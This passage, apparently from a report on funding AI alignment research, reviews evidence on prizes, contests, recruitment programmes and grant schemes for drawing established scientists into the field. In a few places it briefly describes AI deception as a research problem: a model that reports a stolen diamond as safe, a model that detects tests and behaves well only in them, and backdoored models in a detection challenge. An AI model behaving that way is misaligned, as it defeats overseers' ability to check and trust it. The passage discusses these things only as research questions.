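Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani (2011), in *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests*, measured both effects on TopCoder, a website where skilled programmers compete to write algorithms. Each contest lasted 75 minutes, and the site divided the programmers into virtual rooms of about 15 to 20 people who competed against each other on the same problem. Boudreau and colleagues compared 9,661 contests on 645 problems. Some rooms were smaller, mainly because people who had signed up didn't appear, and their absence had little to do with the problem.

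Each extra competitor lowered the average score in a room by about 5 points, from an average of 283, but hardly changed the best score. An extra competitor lowered the best score by about 5 points when the problem belonged to one familiar type, but raised it by about 2 when the problem combined several types, so that nobody knew the right approach.

Alignment is closer to the second kind of problem, so an open contest would probably produce better ideas than a small one. But it would also give each scientist a smaller chance of winning, and so less reason to enter. A funder who wants good ideas from anybody should therefore design a different contest from a funder who wants to attract five particular professors.

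TopCoder's managers saw little difference in performance between contests with and without cash prizes, and only about a third of contests offered them. Programmers competed for a public rating, which also helped them get jobs. But Williams describes a later experiment in which more than 500 programmers worked for ten days on a problem from NASA, the US space agency. Offering some groups a $1,000 cash prize nearly doubled their performance, and the effect was larger for more skilled programmers. Perhaps a rating is enough reason to work hard for an hour but not for ten days. Nobody has run this experiment with established scientists, who would have to give up much more than ten days.

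### Topics that grow after somebody wins a prize

A prize for past work may also attract other people to the subject. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2020), in *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics*, examined 405 prizes that scientists won about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, 11,539 topics in all. They compared each topic with five others in the same discipline that had grown in almost the same way over the ten years before the prize.

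Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics had gained 37% more new entrants than the others and were producing 40% more papers. They had also gained 47% more star scientists (the most cited 5% in their discipline). Nearly half of the new entrants were publishing for the first time. Research money doesn't seem to explain the growth, because topics with NIH funding received about the same amount before and after the prize.

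The figure for star scientists comes closer than anything else in this literature to what alignment funders want, but Jin and colleagues describe their comparison as non-causal. They matched topics on past growth, and a prize committee of experts may know things that past growth doesn't show. For example, the committee might honour work on a kind of microscope because its members can see that every laboratory will soon want one, in which case the topic would have grown without the prize. Also, only 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew their matches.

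The study also links prizes to topics only loosely. It has about four topics for every award, so it includes subjects that a winner worked on but the committee may never have considered. A star who starts publishing on a topic may also continue most of her old research.

Other studies are less encouraging. Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014), in *Matthew*, found that citations to scientists' earlier papers rose only slightly and briefly after the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed them. *Status Spillovers* found that closely related papers by other people lost a substantial share of their citations. Scientists who expect such a loss might avoid the winner's exact subject. Winners often move on to new topics, as George Borjas and Kirk Doran found with Fields medallists.

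Even so, a prestigious annual prize for alignment research might be a cheap experiment. Jin and colleagues found that prizes with money predicted only slightly more growth in citations than prizes without it. Topics grew more when the prize belonged to a single discipline and when the winner had taken up the topic recently. An alignment funder could meet both conditions but would have more trouble creating prestige, since scientists respect a prize largely because of who has won it before.

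### The Millennium Problems and Grigori Perelman

Mathematics should suit inducement prizes better than most sciences, because experts can check a proof. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, an American foundation, offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven famous problems. It required publication and then a two-year wait so that other mathematicians could look for mistakes.

Nearly all of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were already decades old, and every leading mathematician knew that solving one would bring lasting fame. For a mathematician who thought she had a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving one within ten years, the $1 million prize would be worth an average of $1,000, so it added very little incentive to try. The Clay Mathematics Institute seems to have understood this, since its stated aims included showing the public that mathematics still had important open problems.

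The Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded only one of its $1 million Millennium Prizes, to Grigori Perelman, a Russian mathematician who proved the Poincaré conjecture, a 1904 statement about which three-dimensional shapes are really spheres. Perelman had been working on the problem for years before the prize existed. He built on a method by the American mathematician Richard Hamilton that he had learned about in the United States in the early 1990s. He posted his proof online in three papers in 2002 and 2003 and never submitted them to a journal. He refused the Fields Medal in 2006 and the $1 million in 2010, saying of the latter that Hamilton had contributed as much as he had.

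Perelman is unusual, so his refusal doesn't show that other mathematicians would turn down the money. The timing of his work is more useful evidence, because he is the only person to win the prize and he had chosen the problem before anybody offered money for it, much as Jacob Tsimerman was interested in AI safety before OpenAI hired him.

Some mathematicians may have started work on the other six problems because of the prize, but nobody seems to have counted them. A researcher could compare the number of papers on the seven problems before and after 2000 with the number on equally famous problems that the institute left out, but would still have to separate the effect of the money from the effect of being on the list.

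### Contests for alignment research

Alignment funders have offered much smaller sums. In January 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit in California, invited proposals for "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer. Its main example was an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The owner wants the AI to report the theft, but if its training rewarded answers that looked right to people watching the camera, it may learn to say the diamond is safe.

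The Center advertised prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ways to train the AI to answer honestly, and its researchers looked for a situation in which each proposed method would fail. It received 197 proposals, none of which solved the problem. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000.

That works out to about $1,400 per proposal. A professor who earns $250,000 a year makes that in less than two working days, while a graduate student on $40,000 needs almost nine. Anyone who spent a week on a proposal for the money probably earned much closer to the student's salary than to the professor's.

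Later in 2022, a group of AI researchers launched the Inverse Scaling Prize, a $250,000 pool for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Such tasks might reveal problems that grow as AI improves, and the organizers could measure success directly by running the models. They gave 11 entries the lowest prize, $5,000 each, and awarded none of the larger prizes, which went up to $100,000. Researchers at Google then tested still larger models on the 11 tasks and found that performance improved again on six of them. Several of the problems were therefore temporary, even though the entries had met the stated target.

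The Center for AI Safety announced the SafeBench competition in March 2024, offering $250,000 for new ways to measure the safety of AI systems. In 2025 it gave three prizes of $50,000 and five of $20,000. Some winning teams included well-known computer science professors, but these professors already worked on AI or computer security. The papers for two of the three top winners, AgentDojo and Cybench, came out within five months of the announcement, so the prize probably rewarded work their teams had begun before hearing of it, much as a recognition prize would.

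There seems to be no public account of an established scientist from another field taking up alignment because of these contests. This is weak evidence about prizes in general, because the sums were small and the deadlines often short. A $10 million prize with a ten-year deadline might get a different response. But scientists from other fields would still have just as much to learn, and the X Prize suggests that most entrants would have their own reasons for taking part.

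### Stating alignment as a prize problem

A larger prize would also need a clear target, and much of the difficulty of alignment is finding one. Researchers want AI systems to do what people intend in situations that nobody has tested, including when the system is more capable than its testers. But a judge can only check behaviour in tests, and a model might pass because its training has made it reliable or because it can detect when it is being tested.

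Williams gives a simpler example of a target that misses what the funder wants. In 1992 a group of American electricity companies offered $30 million for a very efficient refrigerator. Whirlpool met the technical requirements, but most of the payment depended on sales of at least 250,000. Few people bought the machine, so Whirlpool never received the prize. Alignment funders have no equivalent of a sales test, because the failures they fear most would come after people had begun to rely on the system.

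A funder can also ask for too much. In 1994 the Rockefeller Foundation offered $1 million for a test for gonorrhoea and chlamydia that would suit poor countries. The test had to be 99% accurate, cost less than 25 cents and give immediate results that a health worker with a primary education could interpret after two hours of training. Nobody claimed the money, possibly because there were too many requirements.

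Williams notes that prizes may also lead scientists to keep partial results secret, while grants encourage them to publish. Such secrecy would seriously harm a young field, where people depend on one another's early ideas to find out which questions are worth asking.

Supporters of prizes reply that a funder can offer them for smaller problems with a right answer, rather than for alignment as a whole. In the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, which had prizes totalling $50,000, the organizers hid an unwanted behaviour in some AI models and entrants had to work out which ones. However, a flaw planted on purpose may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

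Mathematical questions are even easier to judge. Williams points out that the Wolfskehl Prize for proving Fermat's Last Theorem left little room for dispute. In 2023 the Alignment Research Center offered $5,000 for an answer to either of two questions from its research about filling in the missing entries of a matrix. A computer scientist could understand them without knowing anything about alignment, so C(d) in the decision rule was close to zero.

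Nobody fully answered either question, but the Center gave three awards of $500 for useful contributions. Two went to established theorists, Elad Hazan of Princeton University and Shalev Ben-David of the University of Waterloo. They almost certainly didn't do it for the money, and the problem was close to their own work, so they didn't have to change subject. But a funder who publishes questions like these learns which theorists find them interesting, and could then invite them to visit for a term.

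## Whether state programmes that recruit star scientists also change their research

Many governments run programmes that pay eminent researchers to come from abroad, often with the aim of moving them permanently. The usual package includes a salary, money to set up a laboratory, posts for staff and sometimes housing. Governments and universities have certainly paid scientists to move full time, take part-time posts or put a university's name on their papers. There is much less evidence that the money has changed what they study.

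### Young scientists who returned to China

China has run more than 200 recruitment programmes. The best known is the Thousand Talents Plan, which began in 2008 and aimed to bring 1,000 academics, executives and entrepreneurs under 55 back from overseas. A youth branch, Young Thousand Talents, followed for academics under 40 with at least three years of postdoctoral research. *Returning Scientists and the Emergence of Chinese Science System* (2019) counts 3,535 recipients of the youth award. *Talent hat, cross-border mobility, and career development in China* (2024) lists the benefits as higher pay, generous research funding and other help with starting a research career in China.

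*Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful* (Shi, Liu and Wang, 2023) compared 399 scientists who accepted a place in the youth branch between 2011 and 2013 with 73 who turned one down. The figures come from *Evaluating the Success of China's "Young Thousand Talents" STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary by SCCEI, a research centre at Stanford University.

| Before the move | Accepted | Declined |
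|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post abroad | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants a year | $4,439 | $30,365 |

Most of the scientists who declined already had a faculty post, so they had less to gain from the offer. According to HKU Business School (2023), where one of the three researchers works, most recruits were postdocs or research fellows, and scientists in the top tenth were less likely to accept an offer. The recruits' output still put them in about the top 15% of early-career researchers in the United States with Chinese surnames. But a funder who wants established scientists is trying to recruit people more like those who declined.

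Shi and colleagues then matched each recruit with a scientist who had stayed at a university abroad. Both had doctorates from the same institution, in the same field and period, and similar early records. After the move, the recruits published 27% more papers than their peers. They also had about 2.4 times as many papers as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of a laboratory. That ratio fell to 1.4 when Shi and colleagues adjusted for funding and team size, so these two factors account for roughly 70% of the gap in last-author papers.

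Money and staff were part of the offer, so this calculation explains how the programme worked without making its effect smaller. The recruits' advantage was clearest in chemistry and the life sciences, which need expensive equipment and large teams. A mathematician would probably gain much less from the same package. The comparison may overstate the programme's effect, because someone who goes home to run a laboratory may be more ambitious than a peer with the same record who stays in someone else's.

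The recruits may well have changed what they studied. A postdoc usually works on a supervisor's projects, whereas the head of a laboratory can choose her own, and Shi and colleagues think the recruits became more likely to pursue their own agendas. If so, the money changed their research by letting them follow their own interests, which may or may not have matched the government's.

Some scientists also had reasons to leave the United States. In 2018 the US Justice Department began the China Initiative, a campaign against economic espionage that made many scientists of Chinese origin afraid of investigation. *Caught in the Crossfire* (2022) found that the number of scientists of Chinese origin returning to China was already rising before 2018 and rose faster afterwards. By 2021 it was five to six times its 2005–2010 level, except in the life sciences. When Song-Chun Zhu, who ran a computer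 vision centre at the University of California, Los Angeles, announced his return, an article widely shared on Chinese social media thanked Donald Trump for sending such scientists home.

### Professorships for established scientists in Germany

Germany's Humboldt Professorship is for leading researchers in any discipline who work abroad. The Humboldt Foundation's *Evaluation of the Alexander von Humboldt Professorship (2017)* describes awards of €5 million for experimental scientists and €3.5 million for theorists, spread over five years, with up to ten winners a year. The host university provides a permanent chair and is expected to match the money.

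The consultancy Technopolis Group evaluated the years 2008 to 2015, when there were 50 winners, using case studies, interviews, publication records and a survey. It concluded that the programme had recruited established stars, largely because winners were free to decide how to spend the money. Many winners went on to build research centres that spanned several faculties. The universities therefore reorganised themselves to suit the newcomers, but the foundation's account of the results doesn't mention any change in the newcomers' subjects. Most of the evidence came from winners and their hosts, who had good reason to speak well of the programme.

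From 2020 to 2024, Germany could award six extra professorships a year in artificial intelligence. Here the government chose the subject, but it could get AI research by hiring people who already did it.

### What Canada got for C$10 million a chair

Canada has evaluated its recruitment more thoroughly. Since 2008, the Canada Excellence Research Chairs programme has given universities up to C$10 million over seven years for each scientist they recruit, which the universities must match. In the first two competitions, the government reserved most of the chairs for four priority areas: the environment, natural resources and energy, health, and information technology.

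The Government of Canada's *Evaluation of the Canada Excellence Research Chairs (CERC) Program* (2015) looked at the first group of 18 chairholders, who all came from abroad and said they would not have moved without the award. Few of the scientists whom universities nominated unsuccessfully moved to Canada anyway, which supports their claim. But half of the universities surveyed had failed to get their first choice. One reported that its preferred candidates weren't interested in a single seven-year term, and 61% said that personal matters, such as a spouse's job, had made recruitment harder.

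A second evaluation, the *Evaluation of the Canada Excellence Research Chairs Program* (2020) by the federal research councils SSHRC and NSERC, compared the chairholders with similar scientists who held an ordinary senior Canada Research Chair. The ordinary chair was worth C$200,000 a year, about a seventh as much as a Canada Excellence Research Chair.

| | Papers a year before | Papers a year after | Increase |
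|---|---|---|---|
| Excellence chairs | 11.6 | 14.2 | 22% |
| Ordinary chairs, recruited from abroad | 8.6 | 11.0 | 28% |
| Ordinary chairs, already in Canada | 7.4 | 9.7 | 31% |

The much larger award was not associated with a larger rise in output. The evaluators give several possible reasons. The chairholders were already very productive and well funded, and some may have used the money for riskier work that takes longer to publish. Moving a laboratory is also slow, and in the first evaluation chairholders took an average of two years to regain their old rate of publication.

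The host universities published about ten more papers a year in the chairholder's field than comparable universities did, but this lead disappeared when the evaluators removed the chairholders' own papers. Most of what Canada could measure was therefore the usual output of productive scientists who had moved to a new university.

A government may be content with that, because it wants the research to happen in its own country. A funder worried about AI existential risk has no reason to care whether a paper comes from Toronto or Munich. If it pays a scientist who already works on alignment to move, it gains only the extra research she does because of the money.

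### After the chair ends, and the recruitment drive since 2025

When the first Canadian chairs were ending, 14 of the chairholders (78%) planned to stay at their universities because they did not want to abandon the laboratories and collaborations they had built. These were only plans, and some depended on finding new money, but they suggest that a long, generous award can keep a scientist in one place after it runs out.

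A laboratory may shrink when a recruitment programme's funding ends, even if the scientist stays. University Affairs' *The C150 Research Chairs program is ending* (2025) reports that many scholars from another Canadian scheme were staying as their funding ended. One of them, the chemist Alán Aspuru-Guzik, was losing the money from two chairs and some American funding, and thought his group might shrink from 40 people to 10.

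In 2025 Canada's new government promised C$100 million to attract researchers, particularly those who had lost funding in the United States. In December it announced a larger plan, worth C$1.7 billion. University Affairs' *Ottawa announces 64 new research chairs in international talent attraction strategy* reports that 64 scholars from 13 countries have received the first of 100 planned chairs, at a cost of C$504 million over eight years, or about C$7.9 million each. The Government of Canada (2026) announced on 27 August that the first round, including a separate programme for younger researchers, came to more than C$541 million.

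Filling nearly two thirds of the planned chairs in nine months is fast. American funding cuts probably helped. People interviewed for the Canadian evaluation had similarly named the first Trump presidency and Brexit as reasons scientists wanted to move. If these laboratories take as long to set up as the earlier ones did, the first useful evidence about their research will arrive around 2029.

### Names on papers in Saudi Arabia

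Some Saudi universities have paid scientists for much less than moving there. A university's place in the Shanghai ranking, a widely used world league table, depends partly on how many of its researchers appear on a list of the world's most highly cited scientists. The data company Clarivate publishes this list, which has about 7,000 names.

In 2011 the journal *Science* reported that universities in Saudi Arabia were offering well-paid adjunct posts to people on the list of highly cited researchers. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian research magazine, the scientists had to visit for a few days a year and name the university as their second affiliation. Times Higher Education's *Secondary affiliations lift King Abdulaziz University in rankings* reports that 122 highly cited researchers listed King Abdulaziz as their second affiliation, more than any other institution, with Harvard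 next.

The ranking's compilers then stopped counting second affiliations, and some researchers began to list a Saudi university first. One was Rafael Luque, a chemist with a full-time post at the University of Córdoba in Spain. In 2023, Córdoba suspended him without pay for 13 years over the affiliation on his papers, according to *The affiliation game between Spanish and Saudi Arabian higher education research institutions* (2023), a report by the consultancy SIRIS Academic. Clarivate's next list had 76 researchers from Saudi institutions, down from 109 a year earlier. In *A turning point for Saudi Arabian affiliations*, SIRIS Academic expected the drop to leave the country with one university in the top 200. The government wants five there by 2030.

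Some of the 109 presumably worked in Saudi Arabia full time. Those who only lent their names had nothing to relearn and gave up no freedom, so even a modest payment was worth taking as long as nobody objected. The main risk was to their reputation, and Luque's case shows that the damage could be severe.

The payments raised the universities' rankings for a time, which was probably their purpose, but gave the scientists no reason to change their research. An alignment organisation that pays a famous scientist to join its advisory board may also be buying prestige without changing the scientist's research, although it might get good advice too.

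### Whether the recruits changed topic

The first Canadian evaluation comes closest to measuring research topics, with graphs that divide the papers of six chairholders into those related to the chair and those unrelated to it. For one chairholder, none of the 144 papers from 2000 to 2010 counted as related, but 38 of the 40 papers from 2011 to 2013 did. He appears to have changed subject almost completely within about a year.

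A simpler and more likely explanation is that the evaluators counted a paper as related if it came out of work under the chair. Canada chose these scientists for their expertise in the chair's subject, so it would be very strange if none of their earlier papers were about it. Other chairholders' graphs have the same sudden break. If the evaluators did count papers this way, the graphs show when the new money took over but don't show whether the scientists changed subject.

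The chairholders' own accounts point the other way. Many said that without the award they would have dropped key parts of their research programme or done fewer and narrower projects. The award let them carry out more of the plans they already had. In interviews for the second evaluation, a few faculty members said the flexible money had let them take on harder and riskier research. This resembles what Azoulay and colleagues found among Hughes investigators, who also chose their own directions.

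The evidence suggests that these programmes mostly let scientists pursue their own agendas somewhere else. This is an inference from how the programmes choose people and what the recruits say, because the evaluations described here compared numbers of papers and citations, not the papers' subjects.

Researchers could use existing methods to test whether recruitment programmes change what scientists study. Shi and colleagues have matched recruits with peers who stayed abroad. Researchers could compare the wording and citations of both groups' papers before and after the recruits moved, as others have done for targeted grants, to see whether the recruits' work shifted towards the host country's priorities. The first Canadian chairs were also awarded long enough ago for researchers to see what their holders studied after the money ended.

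Governments may have good reason not to ask recruits to change subject. Groysberg and Lee, cited by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in a paper on biologists, found that star analysts who changed investment firms to start a new activity did worse for a long time, while those who joined to strengthen an existing activity had only a short dip in performance. Stock analysis is very different from science, but a scientist who changes country and topic together would also have to rebuild a laboratory while learning a new field.

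### What a star's arrival does to colleagues

A recruit who keeps her own agenda might still change her department's research. *How stars matter* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) studied evolutionary biology departments at 140 universities in the United States and Canada from 1980 to 2008. It defined a star as a scientist in the top 10% by citations to earlier papers. Because 106 of the departments hired at least one star from elsewhere, in different years, Agrawal and colleagues could compare departments that had just hired their first star with those that had not yet hired one or never did.

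After a star arrived, the rest of the department produced 46% more per scientist, with papers weighted by citations. Existing members did not improve on average. Most of the gain came from later recruits, whose earlier records were 64% stronger than those of people who had joined before the star.

A department might hire a star because it has just received a large gift, and the gift, rather than the star, might attract the other good recruits. Agrawal and colleagues tested this by looking at developmental biology at the same universities, since that field would probably share in any general increase in money. Developmental biology showed no such improvement when the evolutionary biologists hired a star. Output in the evolutionary biology departments had also been flat in the years before the star came. Agrawal and colleagues are still cautious about calling the result causal, since a gift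 to evolutionary biology alone could produce the same pattern.

Output grew most in the star's own subject. About 9% of existing staff had cited the star's papers, and their output nearly doubled, though from a low base. Much of this increase seems to have come from writing papers with the star. Other existing staff may have published slightly less, perhaps because money and posts went to the star's area, but the estimate is too imprecise to be sure.

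Based on the averages that Agrawal and colleagues report, scientists who had cited the star went from producing about 6% of the department's output, excluding the star's own, to about 18%. The department's research therefore moved towards the star's subject. But these scientists already knew the star's work, so the shift could have happened without anybody changing topic.

These results seem to conflict with the Canadian evaluation, in which the host universities' lead disappeared once the chairholders' papers were excluded. This is partly because Agrawal's team counted papers that colleagues had written with the star, which the Canadian evaluators' method would have removed. The Canadian evaluators also had only a few years of data, and a star takes time to attract other recruits.

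Good researchers do follow a star, and departments outside the top 25 gained the most, which is encouraging for an alignment funder. A star might therefore do more good at a university with no strong alignment group than at one that already has several famous researchers. But the typical recruit in the biology study had already been publishing for almost ten years somewhere else, and Agrawal and colleagues point out that one department's gain was probably another's loss. If alignment worked the same way, hiring a star would mostly gather people who already studied alignment, unless the star could also attract people from other fields.

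## What alignment funders offer: grants, compute, model access and collaborators

Most alignment funders offer academics a grant to spend in their existing post, and usually add computing power, access to AI models or the help of someone who already knows the field. The sums have grown quickly. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the field and the newsletter's main backer, funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. In 2025 Open Philanthropy expected to spend about $40 million on a single call in five months. In 2026, renamed Coefficient Giving, it promised up to $160 million to one new organisation.

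### The schemes

The best documented scheme is the Alignment Project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched it in July 2025. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13 applications. Governments, charities and companies had by then contributed £27 million, an average of about £450,000 a project.

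Canada supports some of these projects through CIFAR, a research organisation. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four awards of $165,000 for one year, with a possible second year. Schmidt Sciences, a charity founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, asked for proposals on trustworthy AI by May 2026. It also ran a smaller pilot on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, described in *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)*.

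| Scheme | Money per project | Length | Besides money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £50,000 to £1 million | 6 to 24 months recommended | Computing, API credits, an expert adviser |
| Canadian awards within it | $165,000 | One year, perhaps two | Computing, expert support |
| Schmidt, trustworthy AI | Up to $5 million | One to three years | Computing, software engineers, API credits |
| Schmidt, interpretability | $300,000 to $1 million | One to three years | Computing, software engineers, API credits |

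API credits pay for a researcher's programs to send text to a company's models over the internet and receive the models' answers.

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* offered grants in 2025 that ranged from a few API credits to enough money to start an organisation. It encouraged people to apply even if they had "barely thought about" the topics. In 2024, ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research, announced Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme with almost four times what the Alignment Project had at its launch.

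AI companies also pay for outside research. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, runs a joint AI Safety Fund. Its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists projects chosen from over 100 proposals. The university projects include a study at Illinois of the cybersecurity risks of AI agents and one at Toronto of how groups of AI systems use sanctions to regulate each other.

OpenAI tried something similar on its own in December 2023, announcing $10 million in Superalignment Fast Grants. Academics could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and OpenAI said they needed no experience in alignment. In May 2024 it dissolved the Superalignment team behind the grants. A professor who had switched to alignment hoping to work with that team would have had to look for other collaborators.

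### What a grant buys in computing time

A machine-learning professor who wins an average Alignment Project grant of £450,000 might spend £250,000 on postdoctoral researchers and travel, leaving £200,000 for computing. At an assumed price of £2 an hour to rent an advanced AI chip, she could buy 100,000 chip-hours. Fine-tuning a medium-sized model on eight chips for two days takes 384 chip-hours and costs £768, so she could run about 260 such experiments, more than most university projects need.

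The professor's £200,000 would cover very little of the cost of training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time. If a company used 20,000 chips for 90 days, the run would take 43.2 million chip-hours and cost about £86 million at the same price. Her money would pay for five hours of that run, and the entire £27 million fund would pay for less than a third of it.

Funders can also give researchers computing power directly. DIGIT, a Scottish technology news site, reported that the Alignment Project had up to £5 million in cloud credits at its launch. Split equally among 60 projects, the full amount would give each about 42,000 chip-hours, but theorists need far less, so groups that run experiments could get more.

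The professor loses this computing when the project ends, because the grant does not cover equipment meant mainly for use after the project. By contrast, autism researchers can keep using the Simons Foundation's family data after a grant ends.

### What money cannot buy

A researcher also needs a company's permission to study its best model. She can ask the model questions and read its answers through an API, but to find out why it answered as it did, she may need its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs) or its weights (the numbers set during training).

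A model that answers honestly in every test may be honest, or it may have learned to recognise tests and behave well in them. The answers are the same in both cases, so she would have to look in the activations for signs that the model treats a question as a test. Companies seldom sell access to the activations of their best models at any price. She can study models whose weights anyone can download, as many academics do, but her findings may not hold for the more capable systems that funders worry about.

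Access can therefore be worth much more to a scientist than it costs the funder. A professor with several grants may hardly notice another £50,000. But if a company lets her examine a model that no other academic can, she can publish results that others are unlikely to publish before her, and scientists get credit for being first. The company may spend little on computing and staff time, although it also risks a leak. In the decision rule, R can be large even when the funder spends little.

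People disagree about how many alignment problems need this access. When Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind for AISI, where he became chief scientist, he believed that most of the safety work he would have wanted to do fitted better inside a company, with its frontier models and large-scale computing. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls that view "a bad take".

Irving now thinks that only some of the work is easiest to do at companies, such as studies that need full access to the internals of the most capable models. He argues that company safety teams pursue a fairly narrow set of ideas, partly because they prefer work that only they can do, and that independent groups may find the ideas that succeed. Irving was about to start an independent organisation when he wrote this, so he had an interest in the conclusion, but he has worked both inside and outside companies.

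### What a mathematician needs

API credits alone would do little to attract the number theorist in the earlier example. She needs a question precise enough to work on and someone who can tell her whether an answer would matter for alignment.

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* divides alignment into questions for particular disciplines, ordered roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, and suggests that readers go straight to their own field. A game theorist can therefore start with a problem about incentives and learn how AI systems are trained later. AISI also says it deliberately chose areas it thinks the AI safety community underrates, so newcomers may face less competition.

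UK AISI also offers an adviser, called a Research Sponsor, which is more unusual. According to its *How to apply*, each shortlisted applicant had about four weeks to improve the proposal with a sponsor. Sponsors could comment on the aims, methods, risks and budget, according to *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). They had no seat on the final panel, so they could not argue for projects they had helped to write. Winners typically speak to their sponsor once a month.

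A monthly call should reduce the cost of relearning, C(d), for very little money, but it is much less help than Eve Marder gave Larry Abbott when he moved into neuroscience.

Sponsors also helped the 41 shortlisted applicants who did not win. If applying itself changes what scientists study, as the Swedish results suggest it might, some of the 41 may now be using other money to work on alignment.

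The Alignment Project will not pay for a number theorist to learn alignment. AISI excludes training costs because it expects teams to have the necessary skills already. When asked whether career changers without much research experience could apply, it said that approval was less likely without evidence of successful work in the field. An eminent number theorist has plenty of research experience but none in alignment, so she would probably do best to apply with a collaborator who has worked in the field. The Simons Foundation's Pivot Fellowship does pay for a year of learning.

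### An organisation built to attract theorists

Resolution, the non-profit that Irving started after leaving AISI, offers theorists colleagues to work with instead of a grant to use at their home institution. Its other founders come from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to AI. Resolution wants 40 to 80 staff within two years, many of them working together in Berkeley. It expects to attract leading theorists because no other large organisation concentrates on alignment theory and because its senior scientists have strong reputations.

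Resolution plans to give its research directors a good deal of freedom over topics and hiring, so they would give up less freedom than ordinary employees. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* puts its salaries well above academic norms, though it will not match the shares that AI companies give their staff. The grant guarantees $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The guaranteed part is about three times the Alignment Project's total, at the exchange rate Transformer used in 2025.

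One of the founders, Daniel Murfet, gave up tenure in pure mathematics to direct research at Timaeus, the kind of move alignment funders hope other mathematicians will make. He did this before the grant existed so, like Jacob Tsimerman, he was already committed to the subject when the large sum arrived.

### When AI systems do part of the research

Resolution expects AI systems to do much of its work. It argues that coding agents, which write and run code with little supervision, have improved enough since late 2025 to carry out experiments, and that frontier models have begun to make progress in mathematical research. But it thinks these systems still lack the judgement to know which theorems are worth proving and which experiments are worth running.

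Groups that run experiments are probably now limited less by a shortage of students and more by a shortage of computing, because one researcher can start many more experiments than before, and each of them uses chips.

The change may be greater for a mathematician, who used to need little beyond a salary and a library. If she used ten AI agents for 200 days a year at a hypothetical £30 a day each, she would spend £60,000, more than the smallest Alignment Project grant. She may also need a company's permission for the first time, because Resolution expects companies to keep some of the best models from wide release for long periods.

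A well-posed problem may also attract her less than it once did, since an AI system might solve it first. Tsimerman's old problems lost their appeal for a similar reason. If Resolution is right, her advantage lies in choosing questions and definitions, and she cannot choose them well in alignment until she understands what the field needs. This makes the person who explains the subject to her more valuable. Resolution admits that mistakes are very hard to catch when research depends on taste, so her experience would also be useful in checking the agents' work.

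### Conditions on the money

AISI recommends that Alignment Project grants last 6 to 24 months, and that projects it funds directly last only 4 to 6 months. Even the longer NIH grants seem to have had only a temporary effect on research topics. A scientist with an 18-month grant would be unwise to give up her old research. She might also choose an easier problem, as Linus Pauling might have done with a one-year grant.

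AISI normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on their milestones. Deci's experiments suggest that rewards tied so closely to progress can feel controlling, although this money goes to the university, not to the scientist. AISI does not usually negotiate the terms. The agreement ends if a scientist moves to another university, which is a drawback for established scientists, whom other universities are most likely to recruit. The researchers own what they invent, but the funders receive a free worldwide licence to use it.

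AISI says it will decide any limits on publication case by case, depending on the project and on who pays for it, so applicants cannot know how much freedom they would lose until they talk to the funder. Scientists in Stern's study gave up a good deal of salary to be able to publish, so this uncertainty makes the funding less attractive. Resolution plans to publish quickly and openly by default, after checking whether a result could also help someone cause harm.

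### Depending on the companies

OpenAI provided about a fifth of the Alignment Project's £27 million (£5.6 million). Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also among UK AISI's partners. Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, so a company could decline to support a project likely to embarrass it. There is no public evidence that any has done so, but outsiders would find it hard to notice because unsuccessful applicants get individual feedback only if AISI shortlisted them.

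Free API credits make researchers dependent on the company that provides them. A group that builds its experiments around one company's model may be unable to repeat them if the company retires the model or stops the credits. A young researcher who needs the company's goodwill for her next paper may also hesitate to publish an unflattering result.

Companies have good reasons to limit access. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy it and try to remove its safeguards, and a rival could use them to learn how it works. Resolution expects companies to withhold some frontier models from outside groups that have not spent heavily on security. It also notes that a company may be unable to share a model if others have a say in who gets it.

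An ordinary mathematics or computer science department is unlikely to meet such security requirements. Resolution gives this as one reason for being large, since many projects can then share the cost of meeting them. If Resolution is right, a professor who wants to study the best models may have to leave her university for a large organisation, which is a much bigger sacrifice than accepting a grant at home.

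Resolution considered joining an AI company, which would have made it easier to get access to models. It stayed independent partly because it may conclude that alignment is very hard, and thinks it could say so more loudly from outside. It also fears that inside a company its researchers would drift towards the urgent, mostly experimental work that companies prefer. But it has only one funder so far, and it expects much of the field's future money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public. Researchers who don't answer to a company's managers can therefore still depend on its success.

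Public funders can change their plans too. When AISI announced the 60 projects, it said a second round would open for applications in summer 2026. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although AISI expects to offer other academic grants. Irving and at least two other members of the alignment team, which ran the project, have left for Resolution, so some grant-holders may have lost the people they expected to advise them. A number theorist deciding whether to spend ten years on alignment would have reason to worry about both changes.

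### Who took the offers

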